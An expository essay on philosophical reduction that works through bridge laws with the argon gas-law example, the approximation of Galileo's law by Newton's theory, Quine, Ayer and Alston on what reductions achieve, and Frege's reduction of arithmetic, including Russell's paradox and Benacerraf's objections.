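It follows that PV = ⅓Nm⟨v²⟩. Since an atom's kinetic energy is ½mv², this is the same as PV = ⅔N⟨½mv²⟩. A physics module from Brock University uses this equation to define temperature in microscopic terms. Substituting the bridge law, ⟨½mv²⟩ = (3/2)kT, into the equation gives the gas law, PV = NkT.

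One mole of argon contains 6.022 × 10²³ atoms and has a mass of 0.03995 kilograms. Suppose it fills a box of 25 litres, or 0.025 cubic metres, and that ⟨v²⟩ is 187,300 metres squared per second squared, which corresponds to a speed of about 433 metres per second. Mechanics alone gives PV = ⅓ × 0.03995 × 187,300 ≈ 2,494 joules, so P ≈ 99,800 pascals, slightly less than normal atmospheric pressure. The mean kinetic energy of an atom is about 6.213 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so by the bridge law the temperature is 300 kelvins, or 27 °C. For one mole, Nk is 8.314 joules per kelvin, so the gas law gives P = 8.314 × 300 / 0.025 ≈ 99,800 pascals, which matches the pressure derived from mechanics.

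This agreement is not evidence for the bridge law, since we could have found the law by setting the two expressions for PV equal. But the bridge law also implies that warming a mole of argon by one kelvin adds (3/2) × 8.314 ≈ 12.5 joules to the kinetic energy of its atoms. This is very close to the heat that a mole of argon in a sealed, rigid box actually absorbs when warmed by one kelvin. Nagel wanted bridge laws to be testable in this way.

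Someone who doubted the gas law but accepted mechanics now has a reason to believe it, but that reason depends on the bridge law and on the assumptions about the atoms. Those assumptions are only roughly true, since real atoms have some size and attract one another slightly. The bridge law also has to be restricted to gases in equilibrium. If all the atoms moved at exactly 433 metres per second, they would have a mean kinetic energy, but the gas would have no temperature in the ordinary sense until collisions had spread out the speeds. Paul Needham argues that an adequate reducing theory must incorporate all such necessary conditions, and he concludes that the temperature of a gas does not reduce to mean molecular kinetic energy. His conclusion concerns the simple identification of the two, so a reducer could accept it and add equilibrium to the definition, but she would then have to define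 equilibrium without using the word "temperature".

### A law that is slightly false

Derivation can fail even where no bridge law is needed. Nagel treated the deduction of Galileo's law from Newton's theory as a standard case of reduction, but the two are inconsistent. Galileo's law implies that a body falling near the ground has constant acceleration, while Newton's theory implies that gravity gets stronger as the body falls.

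For a fall of 100 metres, the difference is easy to calculate. The Earth's radius is about 6,371,000 metres, and gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the centre. If the acceleration at the ground is 9.82 metres per second squared, then at a height of 100 metres it is

9.82 × (6,371,000 / 6,371,100)² ≈ 9.8197.

The acceleration therefore increases by about 0.0003 metres per second squared during the fall, or about three parts in 100,000. Without air resistance, Galileo's law with a constant acceleration of 9.82 gives a fall of about 4.51 seconds, and Newton's theory gives a fall about 0.00006 seconds longer. No one could notice this difference while watching a stone fall from a tower. But Galileo's law implies that the increase is exactly zero, so it contradicts Newton's theory and cannot follow from it unless that theory is inconsistent.

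Nagel replied in 1970 that the auxiliary assumptions may include approximations. If we assume that a falling body's distance from the Earth's centre stays the same, Galileo's law does follow. But this assumption is false, and a deduction from a false premise doesn't show that its conclusion is true.

In 1967 Kenneth Schaffner avoided the false premise by proposing that the reducer should deduce a corrected version of the old theory, which must be strongly analogous to the original. The corrected version should make more accurate predictions and explain both why the original was wrong and why it worked so well. In this example, the corrected law is that the acceleration rises from 9.8197 to 9.8200 m/s² over the last 100 metres of the fall. Galileo's law was wrong because it left out the distance from the Earth's centre, and it worked because 100 metres is a tiny fraction of that distance.

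*Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann 2010) defends Nagel's analysis of how theories reduce to one another, adopting a slightly revised version of Schaffner's account. On this account, one first restricts the reducing theory to the relevant conditions, then uses bridge laws to deduce a corrected version of the theory being reduced.

It is not clear how strong a "strong analogy" must be. Roughly stated, the Second Law of thermodynamics is that an isolated system never leaves equilibrium, so a gas that has spread through a box never gathers in one half again. According to Frigg's *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008), it is generally accepted that the mechanics of molecules can at best justify a probabilistic version of this law. Entropy is greatest at equilibrium, and in the probabilistic version a gas far from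 equilibrium is very unlikely to have lower entropy at a later time. Replacing "never" with "very probably not" changes the kind of claim, whereas correcting Galileo's law only changes a number in the fifth digit. Frigg treats whether the probabilistic law may replace the original as a further question.

Some philosophers of mind and neuroscience, including Paul Churchland and John Bickle, accept that the analogy comes in degrees. On their view, cases range from smooth reductions, which preserve the old theory almost intact, to "bumpy" ones that amount to replacing it. Ronald Endicott objects that replacement is not reduction and that the smooth cases only repeat Nagel's model in other words. The objection has some force, because deducing something only faintly like the old theory would do little to support the old theory itself.

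Galileo's law is a mathematical limit of Newton's theory, since the variation in gravity over 100 metres would shrink towards zero if the Earth's radius grew without bound while the acceleration at the ground stayed the same. But Rosaler (2013), in *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics*, argues that it is misleading to treat this as the general relation between theories in physics and their successors. He prefers to compare the models that two theories give of the same physical system.

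In 1956, John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim made a more drastic proposal, that the new theory need only explain every observation the old one explained and be more systematic. They did not require that the old theory, or a close relative of it, be deducible from the new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that without a structural link between the theories, the success of the new one does not justify continuing to use the old one. By contrast, engineers are justified in using a constant acceleration for short falls, because Newton's theory implies how small their error will be.

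### Three formal worries

If reduction were only deduction with the help of bridge laws, every theory would reduce to itself, since we can deduce any sentence from itself. Every theory would also reduce to every inconsistent theory, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Two theories could also reduce to each other, as the theories of "before" and "at or before" would, yet people who think chemistry reduces to physics do not think physics reduces to chemistry.

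The gas law also raises the last of these worries. Starting from PV = NkT, we can use the same bridge law as before to replace kT with ⅔⟨½mv²⟩ and get the mechanical equation PV = ⅔N⟨½mv²⟩. Kuipers (1982) thinks we expect an asymmetry here, in which the gas law may be evidence for the hypothesis about molecules but we should not be able to deduce the hypothesis from it. If this expectation is correct, he argues, the usual bridge law is too strong to serve as the postulate for a reduction, even if it is true. However, the mechanical equation is only one consequence of the theory of molecules. The gas law and the bridge law together do not imply that atoms bounce off walls or obey Newton's laws, so most of the theory cannot be derived from them.

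Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues hold that the difficulties alleged against Nagel either vanish on closer inspection or turn out to be substantive philosophical questions that do not refute him. This seems right about the formal difficulties. Deducing the gas law from itself won't reassure anyone who doubts it, so reducing a theory to itself is harmless but useless. Nagel's requirement that the reducing theory be well established rules out theories known to be inconsistent. It can't rule out contradictions nobody has noticed, such as the one in Frege's base for arithmetic before Russell found it, but anyone who relies on a theory takes this risk, whether or not they use it for a reduction.

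The direction of reduction needs explaining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Riel holds that when one thing reduces to another, the two are identical but we conceive of them differently, and the direction depends on the difference between the concepts. If the purpose is to justify a doubtful discourse, a simpler answer is that reduction runs from whatever is in doubt to whatever is not. Two people with opposite doubts could then use the same pair of deductions to support reductions in opposite directions.

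### The current debate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers of science have given up on unifying the sciences by reduction, and that straightforward reductions are rare. But many still use Nagel's definition to find interesting relations between theories, and Schaffner allows partial reductions, which leave some exceptions.

Recent work also separates two cases that Nagel treated together. *Another 100 Years of Quantum Interpretation?* (2025) distinguishes the reduction of an old theory to its successor, as in the deduction of Galileo's law, from the reduction of a theory about large things to one about their small parts, as with the gas law. Thomas Nickles denied in 1973 that reduction to a successor explains the old theory, and the paper criticises him for this. Galileo's law supports the criticism, since Newton's theory explains why the law is so nearly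 true.

Philosophers still disagree about the status of bridge laws. *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (2026) argues that neither the reduced theory nor the reducing theory can contain them, because neither has the resources to explain them. If they belonged to no theory, the reduction would rest on something unexplained, so the paper concludes that they belong to a third theory, a "bridge theory". Needham doubts that one can separate the bridge laws from the reducing theory.

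A doubter may care less about which theory contains the bridge law than about why she should believe it. For argon, she can measure how much heat the gas absorbs. There is no comparable measurement for claims about minds or morals, and a bridge law taken on trust may be as doubtful as the claims it was meant to justify. Butterfield and Gomes think that a reducer can sometimes deduce the bridge laws, which would remove the need to take them on trust.

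## What a successful reduction shows

Once a reducer has found her definitions and deduced from the base every claim she hoped to recover, her gain depends on what was wrong with the discourse. Quine's *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969) distinguishes two kinds of work on the foundations of a subject. Conceptual work clarifies concepts by defining some in terms of others, and doctrinal work establishes laws by proving some from others. Ideally, the definitions would replace obscure terms with clear ones, and the proofs would start from obvious truths and end with less obvious ones.

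Definition and justification are connected, because someone who has defined every term can translate every claim into the vocabulary of the base, where it may be easier to check. Carlson, in *Traditional Epistemology and Epistemology Naturalized*, describes definition as the traditional strategy and justification as the goal. But a reducer can define every term and still fail to justify the claims. Suppose the council officer says that on every street in town the average family has fewer than three children. This means that on every street, the number of children divided by the number of households is less than three. If she has visited only five of the town's eighty streets, she cannot prove her claim, even though she understands it perfectly.

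Quine credits David Hume with discovering this problem in our knowledge of the physical world. Hume identified bodies with sense impressions, which made some statements about particular bodies certain. Statements about the future, or about all bodies of some kind, became no more certain, because they go beyond what anyone has experienced.

### Legitimation by elimination

Quine describes a complete translation as "a legitimation by elimination". To eliminate a doubtful concept in this sense, the reducer only has to show that she could stop using it. Her definitions explain how to do everything people do with the concept using only the base. If the definitions work, the concept can't lead anyone into a mistake that the base would have prevented, and the doubter can let people keep it as a convenience. The officer keeps "the average family" because it is shorter than a sentence about sums and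 quotients.

Eliminating a term requires definitions that let a philosopher replace it wherever it occurs. By 1936 Carnap had settled for weaker statements, which give only some of the sentences that imply a sentence containing the term and some that follow from it. Quine thought this gave up the last advantage that philosophical reconstructions had over a psychological study of how people actually arrive at their theories.

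As Quine points out, even a complete translation makes a concept only as legitimate as the concepts of the base. Similarly, how probable a deduction makes a claim depends on how probable its premises are. Suppose a doubter is 90% sure of the base and the definitions are mere stipulations. She should then be at least 90% sure of whatever follows. If the deduction also needs an empirical bridge law of which she is 80% sure, the chance that at least one premise is false could be as high as 10% + 20% = 30%, so the deduction guarantees the conclusion a probability of only 70%. She may already have had better evidence than that for the conclusion, as Quine thinks we do for most of the mathematics derived from set theory.

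### Meaning and consistency

If a doubter suspects that the claims of a discourse are meaningless, the reducer needs only a rule for translating whole sentences and does not have to prove any of them. Even if "The average family on this street has 2.4 children" is false, its translation shows that it makes sense. Quine calls contextual definition "unassailable" for this reason. Once whole sentences have a meaning, their words have a meaningful use, even if nobody can translate the words separately. However, the rule shows only that people *could* use the words sensibly. If the doubter suspects that people have been talking nonsense, the reducer must also argue that they meant something close to the translation.

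A different worry is that the discourse contradicts itself. The answer given for the race official's theory of moments was to translate any proof of a contradiction line by line into the base. This works for every translation that meets two conditions. First, the base must imply the translation of each axiom of the reduced theory, so that the translated proof has the premises it needs. Second, the translation must leave the logical words in place, so that "not A" becomes the denial of whatever A becomes, though it may restrict "every" and "some" as the official's translation did. Each line that followed from earlier lines then still follows from them, and the last line, "P and not P", becomes a contradiction in the base.

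Hence, if the base is consistent, the reduced theory is too. The proof doesn't show that the base is consistent.

The proof also doesn't require the definitions to be faithful or the reduced theory to be true in its original sense. Euclid's geometry implies that through a point not on a given line there is exactly one line that never meets it. In hyperbolic geometry there are infinitely many. In 1868 the Italian mathematician Eugenio Beltrami showed how to interpret hyperbolic geometry inside Euclid's, an example that Butterfield and Gomes treat as a reduction. In a circle of radius 1, "point" means a point inside the circle, and "line" means a chord without its endpoints. Suppose the given line is the horizontal diameter and the given point is half a unit above the centre. A straight line through that point with a slope of 0.2 reaches the level of the diameter 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 units from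 the centre, outside the circle, so the two chords never meet. The same is true for every slope between −0.5 and 0.5, so infinitely many chords through the point miss the diameter.

If "line," "length" and "angle" are suitably redefined in Euclidean terms, the axioms of hyperbolic geometry come out true. So if Euclid's geometry is consistent, hyperbolic geometry is too. But this gives someone who thinks Euclid was right about physical space no reason to change her mind, because "line" no longer means what she meant by it. Showing consistency in this way matters most in mathematics, where a contradiction can go unnoticed for years. People who doubt moral claims rarely worry that those claims contradict one another.

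### Knowledge

In 1956 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer described a pattern he found in many sceptical arguments. McGovern's *A Critical Study of A. J. Ayer on the Problem of Perception* (1972) sets out this pattern for physical objects in four steps.

1. We have no direct awareness of physical objects, so anything we know about them must rest on our experiences.
2. We cannot deduce the existence of physical objects from our experiences, since no description of experiences, however long, implies it.
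3. We cannot infer it by induction either. Induction leads to conclusions about things that someone could at least in principle observe, and on this view nobody ever observes a physical object itself.
4. An inference that is neither deductive nor inductive has no justification, so we do not know that there are physical objects.

Ayer matched each step with a philosophical position that denies it. Naive realists hold that we perceive objects directly, which contradicts step 1. Reductionists deny step 2. They hold that statements about objects are really statements about experiences, so we can deduce them from experiences. Those who take what Ayer called the scientific approach reject step 3 and argue that an induction may move from one kind of thing to another. On the remaining view, which McGovern thinks Ayer favoured, the first three steps are right but the sceptic's conclusion does not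 follow, because inferences of this kind neither need nor can have a further justification.

The pattern also applies to other people's minds. Mrs Okafor's neighbour can tell that Mrs Okafor has a headache only from what she does and says. No description of this behaviour seems to imply a headache, since Mrs Okafor could be pretending. The neighbour has never observed anyone else's headache, so she can generalise only from her own. A reductionist replies that having a headache consists in behaving, or being ready to behave, in certain ways, so a full enough description of the behaviour does imply a headache.

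This reply works only if the neighbour can know the definition just by understanding the words, or can deduce it from things she already knows. The bridge law for the temperature of argon was an empirical claim, and we could test it by measuring heat. If the reductionist about headaches offers an empirical claim, testing it would require cases where someone observed both the behaviour and another person's headache, and the sceptic says there are none.

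Even then, deduction may not be enough. If the definition covers what Mrs Okafor would do in many circumstances, watching her for one evening does not settle whether she satisfies it. But the remaining inference is only from some of her behaviour to more of her behaviour. In the third step, the sceptic objected to inductions whose conclusions nobody could check, and the neighbour can check this one by making a noise and seeing how she reacts.

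A complete deduction would add nothing to our knowledge if we knew the base no better than the claims deduced from it. *Epistemology Naturalized* suggests that Quine gave up on deriving science from experience because every attempt had failed. *Quine's Argument from Despair* finds a stronger reason in his earlier and later work, which is that there is no self-sufficient language of experience, independent of science, to serve as the base. Carlson explains that Quine considered sense data, the supposed immediate objects of experience, to be theoretical posits like physical objects, and less secure ones. Yet Quine still regretted that science could not be translated into the language of experience, because a translation would have shown more explicitly how scientific claims depend on observations. A reduction can therefore be worth having for its clarity even if it makes nothing more certain.

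### Testimony: a reduction without definitions

Philosophers also use "reductionism" for the view that we are justified in believing testimony, or what other people tell us, only if perception, memory and induction give us reason to. Hume argued in 1748 that our trust in witnesses comes entirely from observing that reports usually match the facts.

Suppose the council officer asks the Okafors how many children they have, and they say two. She has already asked forty other households and then met their children, and thirty-eight had given the right number. She can infer that the Okafors' answer is probably right without defining anything. "The Okafors say that they have two children" and "The Okafors have two children" are different claims, and no reductionist about testimony thinks that one is a translation of the other.

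In Quine's terms, this reduction is purely doctrinal. In Ayer's pattern, the reductionist about testimony accepts that a report doesn't imply its own truth but argues that induction is enough. She can argue this because the officer has observed both the reports and the children, whereas nobody has observed both someone's experiences and a physical object that lies beyond all experience.

The trouble with this reduction is that people have too little evidence to carry it out. Hardly anyone has checked more than a tiny fraction of what they believe on the word of others, which includes their own date of birth. C. A. J. Coady objected in 1992 that Hume's phrase "our observation" hides this problem. If it means my own observations, there are far too few of them. If it means the observations of people in general, I know about most of those only because others have told me, so the argument assumes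 the reliability of testimony in order to prove it. A reductionist can reply that she needs to justify only particular reports, one at a time, as the officer does. This more modest aim leaves open whether anyone could justify trust in testimony as a whole without relying on testimony.

### Fewer kinds of thing

Reducers also hope to believe in fewer kinds of thing. *Ontological Commitment* (Bricker 2016) defines a theory's ontological commitments as the entities, or kinds of entity, that exist according to the theory. On Quine's criterion, a theory is committed to an entity if its variables must range over that entity for its statements to be true. For example, "There are three holes in this piece of cheese" seems to need a variable that ranges over holes. Van Inwagen's well-known paraphrase, "This piece of cheese is triply perforate", mentions only the cheese.

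To do without holes, the reducer needs to paraphrase every sentence about them that she wants to keep, and a single predicate won't be enough. "There are more holes in this piece than in that one" would need either a separate predicate for each number or some way of comparing numbers. If she brings in numbers or sets, she may end up with more kinds of thing than she started with. Quine notes that some philosophers would rather accept physical objects outright than accept all the sets needed to construct them from experiences.

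### A translation runs both ways

In *Ontological Commitments* (1958), the American philosopher Alston argued that translating a sentence cannot free us from believing that something exists. His example came from Morton White, who wanted to avoid concluding that the universe contains possibilities. White suggested replacing "There is a possibility that James will come" with a statement about a statement: "The statement that James will come is not certainly false."

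Alston argued that if the translation is adequate, people use the two sentences to make the same assertion, so anyone who utters the second asserts that there is a possibility just as much as if she had uttered the first. If the translation is inadequate, White has not shown that he can say what he wanted to say without mentioning possibilities. By the same reasoning, someone who translates claims about minds into claims about bodies may have shown that talk of bodies involved minds all along. In Alston's comparison, a man who fears policemen would take no comfort from learning that he can replace "There is a policeman around the corner" with "Policemanship is exemplified around the corner".

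White might have replied that only the original sentence implies that possibilities are "ultimately real". Alston answered that if it does, the translation leaves out part of its meaning, and that if nobody can explain what "ultimately real" means, the translation has removed a confusion rather than a belief. He thought the real use of such translations was to remove confusions. "There is a possibility that James will come" resembles "There is a fruit that James will eat", and because we can sensibly ask where the fruit is and what its parts are, we are tempted to ask the same about the possibility. Seeing that a sentence with different grammar would do just as well removes the temptation. If someone found the sentence about certainty more confusing, we could help her by translating in the other direction.

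Alston is right that a change of wording does not change what a speaker believes. But his example works because the translation preserves the man's reason for fear, since whoever exemplifies policemanship around the corner can still arrest him. The worry about the average family was that the street might have a sixth household with a fractional number of children, and 9 / 5 = 1.8 does not imply that it does. The officer could agree that "there is an average family", provided she meant no more by it than the translation does, and the council would still have only five households to house. A translation can therefore relieve someone of a belief she reached only by trusting the grammar.

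A reducer can also escape Alston's dilemma by giving up the claim that the two sentences make the same assertion, as people who offer explications or logical constructions usually do. Alston granted that a physicist might stop assuming that there are electrons, given a theory that served the same purpose without any sentence meaning "There are electrons". But that would replace the old theory without justifying it. The closer a definition stays to the old meaning, the better it justifies the old claims, and the harder it is to avoid what they commit us to.

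The symmetry also affects knowledge. Suppose Mrs Okafor's neighbour is 95% sure of a description of her behaviour, but only 30% sure that she has a headache. If a philosopher convinces the neighbour that the two statements are equivalent, the neighbour should be equally sure of both, but logic does not determine whether to raise the lower figure or reduce the higher one. Someone with strong enough doubts about headaches could reasonably conclude that they had been too confident about the behaviour, or that the definition was wrong.

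### What gives a reduction its direction

One reply to the symmetry is that we understand the base first. A child can count the children in a household without having heard of averages, but nobody could understand "the average family has 1.8 children" without understanding "children". This reply works for averages but fails for many reductions that philosophers take seriously. Carlson quotes Quine's remark that we describe sensory qualities by mentioning public things, as when we say something smells like rotten eggs. If we understand talk of eggs before talk of smells, then anyone who reduces eggs to experiences has the order backwards. Chemists also understood the word "water" long before anybody had the concept of H₂O.

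Another reply is that the base explains the reduced discourse. If the Okafors have another baby, the average on the street rises to 10 / 5 = 2. The birth explains the rise, not the other way around. Many philosophers say that in such cases the facts about the households *ground* the fact about the average, meaning that the average is what it is in virtue of them. Grounding has a direction, but it isn't enough for reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can accept that a bodily state is more fundamental than a pain while denying that the pain reduces to it. A reducer who thinks that her translation states the very same fact as the original would also have to say that the fact explains itself, unless an explanation can depend on how we describe a fact as well as on what the fact is.

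van Riel, in *From Water to H2O*, takes up this last suggestion. On his view, a reduction gets its direction from a difference between two concepts of the same thing, such as water and H₂O. His example is a pond in which mosquito larvae sink after someone adds washing-up liquid. The everyday explanation is that the liquid weakens the surface that was holding the larvae up. The chemist explains the weakening by the breaking of hydrogen bonds, which depends on what water is made of. The concept of H₂O includes the concepts of hydrogen and oxygen, while the concept of water doesn't include them.

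His definition has three parts:

- A property is *relevant* to a type of event if events of that type happen, at least sometimes, in virtue of something's having the property.
- One concept is more *transparent* than another, with respect to a type of event, if the concepts that make it up pick out more of the relevant properties.
- An expression reduces to another, with respect to a type of event, if both apply to the same things in every possible case and the concept expressed by the second is the more transparent.

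It follows that one thing reduces to another only with respect to some type of event. Van Riel accepts this, and he calls a reduction universal when it holds for every type of event that could occur in virtue of the property in question.

The definition is rather easy to satisfy because it counts properties. "H₂O with ten electrons in each molecule" applies to the same stuff as "H₂O" and mentions one more property that matters to hydrogen bonds. The account needs some rule against padding, since otherwise H₂O would reduce to H₂O with ten electrons in each molecule, which is only a longer description.

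Still, it allows a good answer to Alston. Someone who believes in H₂O already believes in water, whether or not she knows it, and there is nothing wrong with that. The reduction keeps water in the world but corrects anyone who had counted water and H₂O as two substances. This answer requires something with which to identify the reduced entity, so it suits explicit definitions better than contextual ones, such as a definition of "the average family", which doesn't name any household.

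van Riel's direction can differ from the direction that a doubter needs. The concept of H₂O gives better explanations, but people were certain that there was water in their cups when chemists were still wrong about its composition. In 1808 John Dalton thought that it contained one atom of hydrogen for each atom of oxygen. At that time, what people knew about water was evidence for or against theories of its atoms, and those theories could not have made anyone surer that there was water. A reducer who wants to justify a doubtful discourse therefore has to argue, separately from any improvement in explanation, that we know the base better than the claims she derives from it.

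## Reducing arithmetic to logic and sets

Hardly anyone doubts that 2 + 2 = 4, so a reduction of arithmetic can at most explain how we know it.

### The problem of mathematical knowledge

Benacerraf (1973), in *Mathematical Truth*, made two demands of any account of mathematics and argued that they pull against each other. He compared these sentences:

- There are at least three large cities older than New York.
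- There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17.

Benacerraf compared two sentences, "There are at least three large cities older than New York" and "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17." A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. London, Paris and Rome make the first sentence true, and 28, 496 and 8,128 seem to make the second true in the same way. Benacerraf held that an account of truth must treat the two sentences alike, in which case "28" names an object just as "London" does.

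He also demanded that the account allow for mathematical knowledge. He thought knowing something normally requires a causal connection to it. If Hermione knows the black object in her hand is a truffle, its being a truffle helps to explain why she believes it is one. The number 28 has no location and causes nothing, so it is hard to see how anyone could know that it is perfect.

If we stipulate that a mathematical sentence is true when we can prove it from certain axioms, mathematical knowledge becomes easy to explain, since we know how to check proofs. Benacerraf objected that this doesn't explain why the sentences we can prove are *true*. We could just as well apply the word "true" to every sentence with an even number of horseshoes (a logical symbol for "if").

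Balaguer, in *A Platonist Epistemology*, accepts both demands and responds that every mathematical object that could exist does exist. If so, any consistent mathematical theory correctly describes some objects, and a mathematician can describe them without any contact with them. But she still needs to know that her theory is consistent, and someone who doubts that any numbers exist is unlikely to accept that all possible ones do.

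A philosopher can try to justify arithmetic by showing that claims about numbers are really claims of logic. If this succeeds, we know those claims in whatever way we know logic.

### Numbers from matching

The German mathematician Gottlob Frege attempted this reduction between 1879 and 1903. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Theorem and Foundations for Arithmetic* (1998), he wanted to explain our knowledge of arithmetic without appealing to the faculty of intuition, which Immanuel Kant thought mathematics needed in addition to reasoning.

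Frege began by observing that a statement of number is about a concept. The same body of soldiers can be counted as 1 army, 5 divisions, 25 regiments or 24,000 people, so nobody can say how many there are without saying what they are counting.

He then explained what it is for two concepts to have the same number, without mentioning numbers. If every household on a street has exactly one letterbox, and every letterbox belongs to exactly one household, there are as many letterboxes as households. A postman could see this without being able to count. In general, the Fs and the Gs match one-to-one if some relation links each F to exactly one G and each G to exactly one F. "Exactly one" needs only the logical vocabulary that Russell later used to analyse "the". This gives a principle that philosophers now call Hume's Principle, after a remark of David Hume's that Frege quoted:

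the number of Fs = the number of Gs if and only if the Fs and the Gs match one-to-one.

Hume's Principle is a contextual definition, since it explains "the number of Fs" only as it occurs in sentences of this form. Frege could now define particular numbers:

- 0 is the number of things that are not identical with themselves.
- 1 is the number of things identical with 0.
- 2 is the number of things identical with 0 or 1.

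Frege defined 0 as the number of the concept *not identical with itself*, which logic alone guarantees to be empty. In his definition of succession, a number x *immediately precedes* y, and y is a *successor* of x, if there is a concept F and a thing w that is F such that y is the number of Fs and x is the number of Fs other than w. For example, if the Okafors are one of five households on a street, there are four other households on it, so 4 immediately precedes 5.

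The list "0, 1, 2 and so on" still does not define "natural number", because "and so on" needs explaining. A concept is *hereditary* if, whenever it applies to something, it also applies to whatever immediately follows that thing. In effect, Frege defined a natural number as anything that falls under every hereditary concept that 0 falls under. This definition almost immediately implies mathematical induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and the property always passes from a natural number to its successor, then every natural number has it.

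### Why the numbers never run out

Frege still had to prove that every natural number has a successor. His idea was to count the numbers themselves. There are three natural numbers up to and including 2 (0, 1 and 2), and 3 is the successor of 2. He proved by induction that, for every natural number n, the number of natural numbers up to and including n is the successor of n.

1. The only number up to 0 is 0. If we leave it out, nothing remains, and the number of nothing is 0. So by the definition of "immediately precedes", 0 immediately precedes the number of numbers up to 0.
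2. Suppose that n immediately precedes the number of numbers up to n, and let m be the successor of n. Hume's Principle implies that n immediately precedes only one thing, so m *is* the number of numbers up to n.
3. The numbers up to m are the numbers up to n together with m itself. If we leave out m, the numbers up to n remain, and by step 2 their number is m.
4. So m immediately precedes the number of numbers up to m. The property has passed from n to m, and by induction every natural number has it.

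Step 3 relies on a separate proof that m is not already among the numbers up to n. Frege also had to show that a successor of a natural number is itself a natural number, which follows quickly from the definition.

The other standard axioms of arithmetic, due to Richard Dedekind and Giuseppe Peano, also follow from Hume's Principle. They are that 0 is a natural number, that it is not the successor of any natural number, and that different numbers have different successors. If n′ is the successor of n, we can define addition by the rules n + 0 = n and n + m′ = (n + m)′. Then

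2 + 2 = (2 + 1)′ = ((2 + 0)′)′ = (2′)′ = 3′ = 4.

Logicians call the derivation of these axioms in second-order logic Frege's Theorem.

### Basic Law V and Russell's paradox

Frege thought Hume's Principle was inadequate as a definition of number. It determines whether the number of households is the number of letterboxes, but not whether the number of households is Julius Caesar. Nobody is likely to confuse a number with Caesar, but Frege complained that a similar definition did nothing to prevent such a confusion. He concluded that he had to say which objects the numbers are.

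His answer used *extensions*. The extension of a concept is something like the set of things that fall under it. Frege identified the number of Fs with the extension of the concept "matches the Fs one-to-one", so that the number 2 collects every concept with exactly two things under it. He took extensions to obey a principle he called Basic Law V:

the extension of F = the extension of G if and only if F and G apply to the same things.

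Frege derived Hume's Principle from this law. In 1902, as the second volume of his main work was going to press, Russell wrote to him that the system was contradictory. Deriving the contradiction takes four steps.

1. Let R be the concept "is the extension of some concept that it does not fall under". The extension of "household on this street" is not a household, so it falls under R.
2. R is a concept, so it has an extension. Call it r.
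3. Suppose that r falls under R. Then r is the extension of some concept F that r does not fall under. Since r is the extension of both F and R, Basic Law V implies that F and R apply to the same things. So r does not fall under R, which contradicts the supposition. Hence r does not fall under R.
4. But then r is the extension of a concept that it does not fall under, namely R. So r does fall under R.

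Basic Law V fails because it requires more extensions than there are objects to serve as them. If there are three objects, a concept may or may not apply to each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 concepts that differ in what they apply to. The law requires a different extension for each of the eight, but there are only three objects. Adding objects does not help, since n objects give 2ⁿ concepts, and Georg Cantor had proved that concepts also outnumber objects when there are infinitely many.

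Hume's Principle requires far fewer objects. In a world of three objects it would need only four numbers, 0 to 3, but that is still one more than the world contains. The same shortfall makes Hume's Principle false in every finite world, but it can be true in an infinite one. Suppose the objects are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let 0 serve as the number of every infinite concept, and n + 1 as the number of every concept with n things under it. Two concepts then have the same number exactly when they match, so Hume's Principle is consistent if ordinary mathematics is.

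Frege proposed a repair to Basic Law V, but Quine later showed that the repaired law would allow at most one object to exist. Philosophers saw only much later how much of Frege's work survived. Charles Parsons noted in 1965 that Hume's Principle implies the axioms of arithmetic, and Richard Heck showed in 1993 that Frege had needed Basic Law V only to derive Hume's Principle.

### Is 1 a member of 3?

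After Russell's letter, mathematicians wrote axioms for sets that avoid the known contradictions. These axioms do not provide a set of all pairs to serve as Frege's 2, so anyone reducing arithmetic to sets has to use other sets as the numbers. Ernst Zermelo and John von Neumann both took 0 to be the empty set, ∅. Zermelo let each later number be the set whose only member is the number before it, while von Neumann let each number be the set of all smaller numbers.

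| Number | Zermelo | von Neumann |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | ∅ |
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {{∅}} | {∅, {∅}} |
| 3 | {{{∅}}} | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} |

Zermelo's 3 has 2 as its only member, while von Neumann's has 0, 1 and 2, so 1 is a member of 3 only under von Neumann's definition. The axioms of arithmetic follow from either definition once we take "every number" to mean every set in that definition's infinite sequence.

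Benacerraf (1965), in *What Numbers Could Not Be*, imagined two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learned set theory before arithmetic. Ernie was taught that the numbers are von Neumann's sets, and Johnny that they are Zermelo's. They agree about every sum, and they agree that a set has n members exactly when its members can be matched one-to-one with the numbers from 1 to n. But Ernie thinks that 3 belongs to 17 and that 17 has seventeen members, while Johnny thinks that 3 does not belong to 17 and that 17 has one member. When they ask ordinary people who is right, they get blank stares.

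1. If 3 is a set, it is some particular set.
2. Ernie and Johnny identify 3 with different sets, so at most one of them is right.
3. Both accounts yield the laws of arithmetic and explain counting, which is all that we can ask of an account of number.
4. If one of the accounts were right, there would be some reason to prefer it. But they differ only on points that have no connection with how we use number words.
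5. So 3 is neither of these sets. The same reasoning applies to every other set that someone might propose, and therefore numbers are not sets.

Benacerraf considered whether Frege's choice was better, since "seventeen" might describe the class of lions in a zoo much as "vanishing" describes the Cherokees. He thought the grammar counted against this, because number words behave more like "all" and "some" than like adjectives. That is why we can say "the five lovely little square blue tiles" but can't move "five" later in the phrase.

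Step 4 is the most open to challenge. Someone might hold that 3 is one of these sets but that we will never know which. Benacerraf thought this "hardly tenable", and it does seem odd that the meaning of "3", which we gave it, should depend on something we could never find out. But a reducer can avoid the question by not claiming to have discovered what numbers were all along.

Frege had seen the difficulty in 1884. Butterfield and Gomes report that he raised it against his own definition, remarking that we call one extension wider than another but never say this of numbers. He replied that nothing prevents us from starting to talk this way. Quine wasn't troubled by the difficulty either, and treated the choice between sets like the choice between definitions of the ordered pair. He held that any *progression* will do, meaning any infinite series in which each member has only finitely many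 members before it. Benacerraf thought this too permissive. He also required that a mechanical procedure could work out the progression's order, because we expect to be able to calculate which of two numbers is greater. He later withdrew this requirement.

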